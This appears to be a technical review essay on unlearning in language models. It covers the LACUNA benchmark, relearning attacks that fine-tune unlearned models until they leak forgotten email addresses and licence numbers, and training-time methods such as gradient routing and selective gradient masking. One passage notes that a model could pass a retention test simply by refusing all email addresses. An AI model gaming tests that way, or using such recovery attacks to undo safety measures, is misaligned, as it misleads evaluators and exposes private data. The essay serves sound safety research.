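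The retention test is easier to pass than it sounds, because the forget and retain sets always contain different kinds of detail. For example, a model might have to forget some people's email addresses but keep other people's licence numbers. It could pass by refusing to give out any email addresses at all, and the retain score would not reflect this.

### Which details came back

To see whether the details were gone, Boglioni and colleagues briefly fine-tuned the unlearned models on questions about other people, whose memorised details had not been targeted for unlearning. They then prompted each model up to 200 times per person and counted how many of the 100 forgotten profiles it leaked at least once. For email addresses, the models unlearned with AlphaEdit and MemFlex leaked many profiles, those unlearned with SimNPO leaked fewer, and those unlearned with OracleGrad leaked the fewest.

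MemFlex on the 7B model is the most informative case. MemFlex and OracleGrad both reduced recall of the email addresses to 1.6% of tokens and had the same effect on MMLU. On the forgotten addresses, only the attack revealed a difference between the two methods.

OracleGrad lost its advantage over SimNPO on phone numbers and licence numbers, where the two resisted the attack equally well. For licence numbers, both methods leaked the same people's details, and the researchers suspect that some profiles are hard to unlearn. They can't explain why MemFlex leaked no phone numbers on the 7B model. SimNPO's resistance on the 7B model may come partly from the damage it did, because the model lost 25 points on MMLU and may also have lost some of its ability to answer the attacker's questions.

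The attack was mild. It appears to have trained only small adapters in the last two layers, as the instruction tuning it copied did, so it could not undo a suppression mechanism in an earlier layer. For every kind of detail, the 7B model leaked less than the 1B model, and the researchers don't know whether the larger model forgets better or the attack was too weak for it.

### Reconciling the two results

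Boglioni and colleagues conclude that precise targeting can make unlearning more robust, but in a controlled experiment where the true location was known, Lee and colleagues found no benefit from training the correct weights. The LACUNA paper understates this disagreement when it cites the earlier study as showing that success doesn't depend on training the weights that localisation techniques select.

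The two studies measured different things. Lee and colleagues tested what a model produces straight after unlearning, and the LACUNA results on phone numbers, birth cities and licences also show that a method can do well on this test while changing the wrong weights. The evidence that changing the right weights matters comes mainly from the attack. Deeb and Roger's experiment with frozen halves supports this, since unlearning in the wrong half only hid the birthdays. So the location may matter little for hiding a fact and more for removing it.

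LACUNA alone can't confirm this, because OracleGrad differs from its competitors in more than location. It uses another loss, balances the forget and retain sets differently, and trains only 15% of the eligible weights. Any of these could have reduced the damage or made the forgetting last. LACUNA lacks the control that Lee and colleagues had, a run of the same method on the wrong weights. This control would be easy to add, since the six groups occupy only 30% of the eligible weights and a false 15% could be drawn from the rest. If training the wrong weights produced equal forgetting but more leakage, the two studies would be consistent. If it produced no more leakage than OracleGrad, the benefit would have come from the loss or from changing fewer weights.

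How the models learned the facts could also matter. Lee and colleagues taught the forget set by itself in a final round of fine-tuning, and Deeb and Roger suspect that knowledge learned this way is shallow and easy to reverse. LACUNA's models learned the profiles alongside billions of tokens of ordinary text. This is closer to pretraining, but in pretraining a model learns a fact from scattered mentions, with every weight free to change.

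### Why LACUNA cannot test a layer score

LACUNA's masks are random, so each layer contains about the same share of correct weights, 15%. A method that gives every weight in a layer the same score therefore has a precision of 0.5. For example, two layers of equal size might have scores of 0.7 and 0.3. A correct weight is equally likely to come from either layer, and so is an incorrect one. The correct weight has the higher score a quarter of the time and ties half the time. Ties count as half, so the precision is 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5. The same holds for any number of layers with any scores.

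Knowledge density and average causal tracing effects would both get exactly this result if we gave each weight its layer's score. The result would not show whether these scores can be used to identify a layer that holds more facts than its neighbours, because LACUNA contains no such layer. The experiments by Chang and colleagues and Lee and colleagues have the same limit, since they too drew their neurons at random from the whole model. In Lee and colleagues' experiment, each layer held nearly equal numbers of correct and wrong vectors, so the comparison shows that the choice within layers hardly mattered, but not whether the choice between layers matters.

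Methods that change only a few matrices also can't score high on precision. AlphaEdit edited the last MLP matrix in layers 4 to 8, a range that Boglioni and colleagues took from its developers instead of running causal tracing on their own models. Based on the 1B model's standard dimensions, these five matrices hold about 9% of the eligible weights. Even if AlphaEdit had changed every correct weight in them and no others, the remaining 91% would have tied at zero, and its precision would have been about 0.545. The researchers also measured precision within only the components that AlphaEdit and MemFlex could edit, and it was no better. This is good evidence that the methods don't single out the correct weights inside a matrix, but it doesn't show that they chose the wrong matrices.

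Localisation methods may not need to single out scattered weights in an ordinary model. ROME and its successors assume that facts sit in the value columns of particular MLPs, and LACUNA prevents this by forcing each group of profiles into isolated weights all over the model. A method that fails to find those weights could still find facts that a model has stored without this constraint. Boglioni and colleagues acknowledge that storage in ordinary models may not be very localised at all.

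To test layer scores, researchers would have to concentrate the profiles in particular layers. The 1B model has 14 eligible layers, so 5% of the weights would fill 70% of one layer, and each group could have a layer of its own. Researchers could then check whether density, causal tracing or path patching ranks that layer first. A single layer might not be able to learn the profiles, but that failure would help show how many layers recall needs. Deeb and Roger came closest to this design with their frozen halves, but they used them to test unlearning rather than a localisation score.

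### Deciding the location during training

LACUNA's masks come from research that aims to confine dangerous knowledge to known weights during training, so that developers could delete those weights afterwards without searching for them.

Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, do this by blocking parts of the gradient, depending on the text. They replace an activation $\mathbf{a}$ with

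$$\mathbf{a}' = \mathbf{m}\odot\mathbf{a} + (1-\mathbf{m})\odot\text{stop}(\mathbf{a})$$

where $\mathbf{m}$ is a mask of zeros and ones, and "stop" passes on the value of $\mathbf{a}$ but blocks its gradient. The two terms always add up to $\mathbf{a}$, so the model's output doesn't change. During the backward pass, the gradient gets through only where $\mathbf{m}$ is 1. A developer can thus let every part of the model take part in predicting a text while limiting which parts learn from it.

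The researchers trained a 28-million-parameter model on children's stories and used gradient routing to steer what it learned from stories about trees and forests toward extra MLP neurons, which they deleted after training. They varied how many of the forest stories were labelled. When some labels were missing, gradient routing removed more of the model's knowledge of forests than training without the labelled stories did. The researchers attribute this to what they call absorption. Once the extra neurons have learned about forests from labelled stories, they also help predict the unlabelled ones, which leaves less for the other neurons to learn. When every forest story was labelled, leaving the stories out was the most robust method, and gradient routing did no better than RMU after a correction for its general loss of performance.

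Deletion can also remove more than intended. In a model with 0.7 billion parameters, the researchers routed 20 virology-related words to 80 MLP neurons in each of the first eight layers. Deleting these neurons raised the loss by 1.69 on biology texts and by 1.94 on ordinary web text. The loss increase was larger on biology only after the researchers briefly fine-tuned the model on ordinary text and then retrained it on two biology examples. The loss was then 0.18 above its original level on biology and 0.03 above it on ordinary text.

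Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, changed the masks to separate the two kinds of knowledge more strictly. Blocking the gradient at a neuron's activation stops the update to its key but not to its value vector, which the gradient reaches first. Their method, selective gradient masking, instead blocks the weight updates themselves. It reserves some attention heads and MLP neurons in every layer and treats three kinds of text differently.

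| Text | During prediction | Weights that learn |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as the topic to remove | Whole model active | Reserved weights only |
| Labelled as other text | Reserved weights set to zero | All other weights |
| Unlabelled | Whole model active | All weights |

The method in the middle row trains the rest of the model to work without the reserved weights. LACUNA has no such step, and its training on ordinary text updates the correct weights along with all the others, so they come to serve general purposes too. Setting them to zero would probably damage the model, because deleting a fact from a known location is safe only if nothing else depends on the same weights.

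Shilov and colleagues trained a 254-million-parameter model on English Wikipedia and removed its knowledge of biology. They then measured how much biology text the model needed to match a normally trained model on biology again.

| Method | Biology text needed |
|---|---|
| RMU | 13 million tokens |
| Training without biology articles | 85 million tokens |
| Selective gradient masking | 92 million tokens |
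| Training without biology, medicine, chemistry or earth science | 92 million tokens |

By this measure, deleting the reserved weights removed knowledge of biology about as thoroughly as never training on it. At the same level of forgetting, the method kept more knowledge of other topics than either form of filtering, but it needed 6% more computation to reach a given performance on general text. Among smaller models, with 8 to 64 million parameters, less knowledge from unlabelled text leaked into the other weights in the larger ones. It is unknown whether this trend continues in models a thousand times larger.

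Both methods require the developer to decide what to remove before training starts, so neither can be used on a finished model. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) adapts selective masking to move knowledge in an existing mixture-of-experts model. In such a model, each layer has many alternative MLPs, called experts, and a router picks a few for each token. Text on the hazardous topic trains only a set of designated experts, and general text trains only the original ones, with the designated experts switched off. The paper argues that the original experts will gradually lose the hazardous knowledge because training on general text does not reinforce it. However, attention and the MLPs that every token passes through stay frozen, so any hazardous knowledge in those weights would remain after a developer deleted the designated experts.
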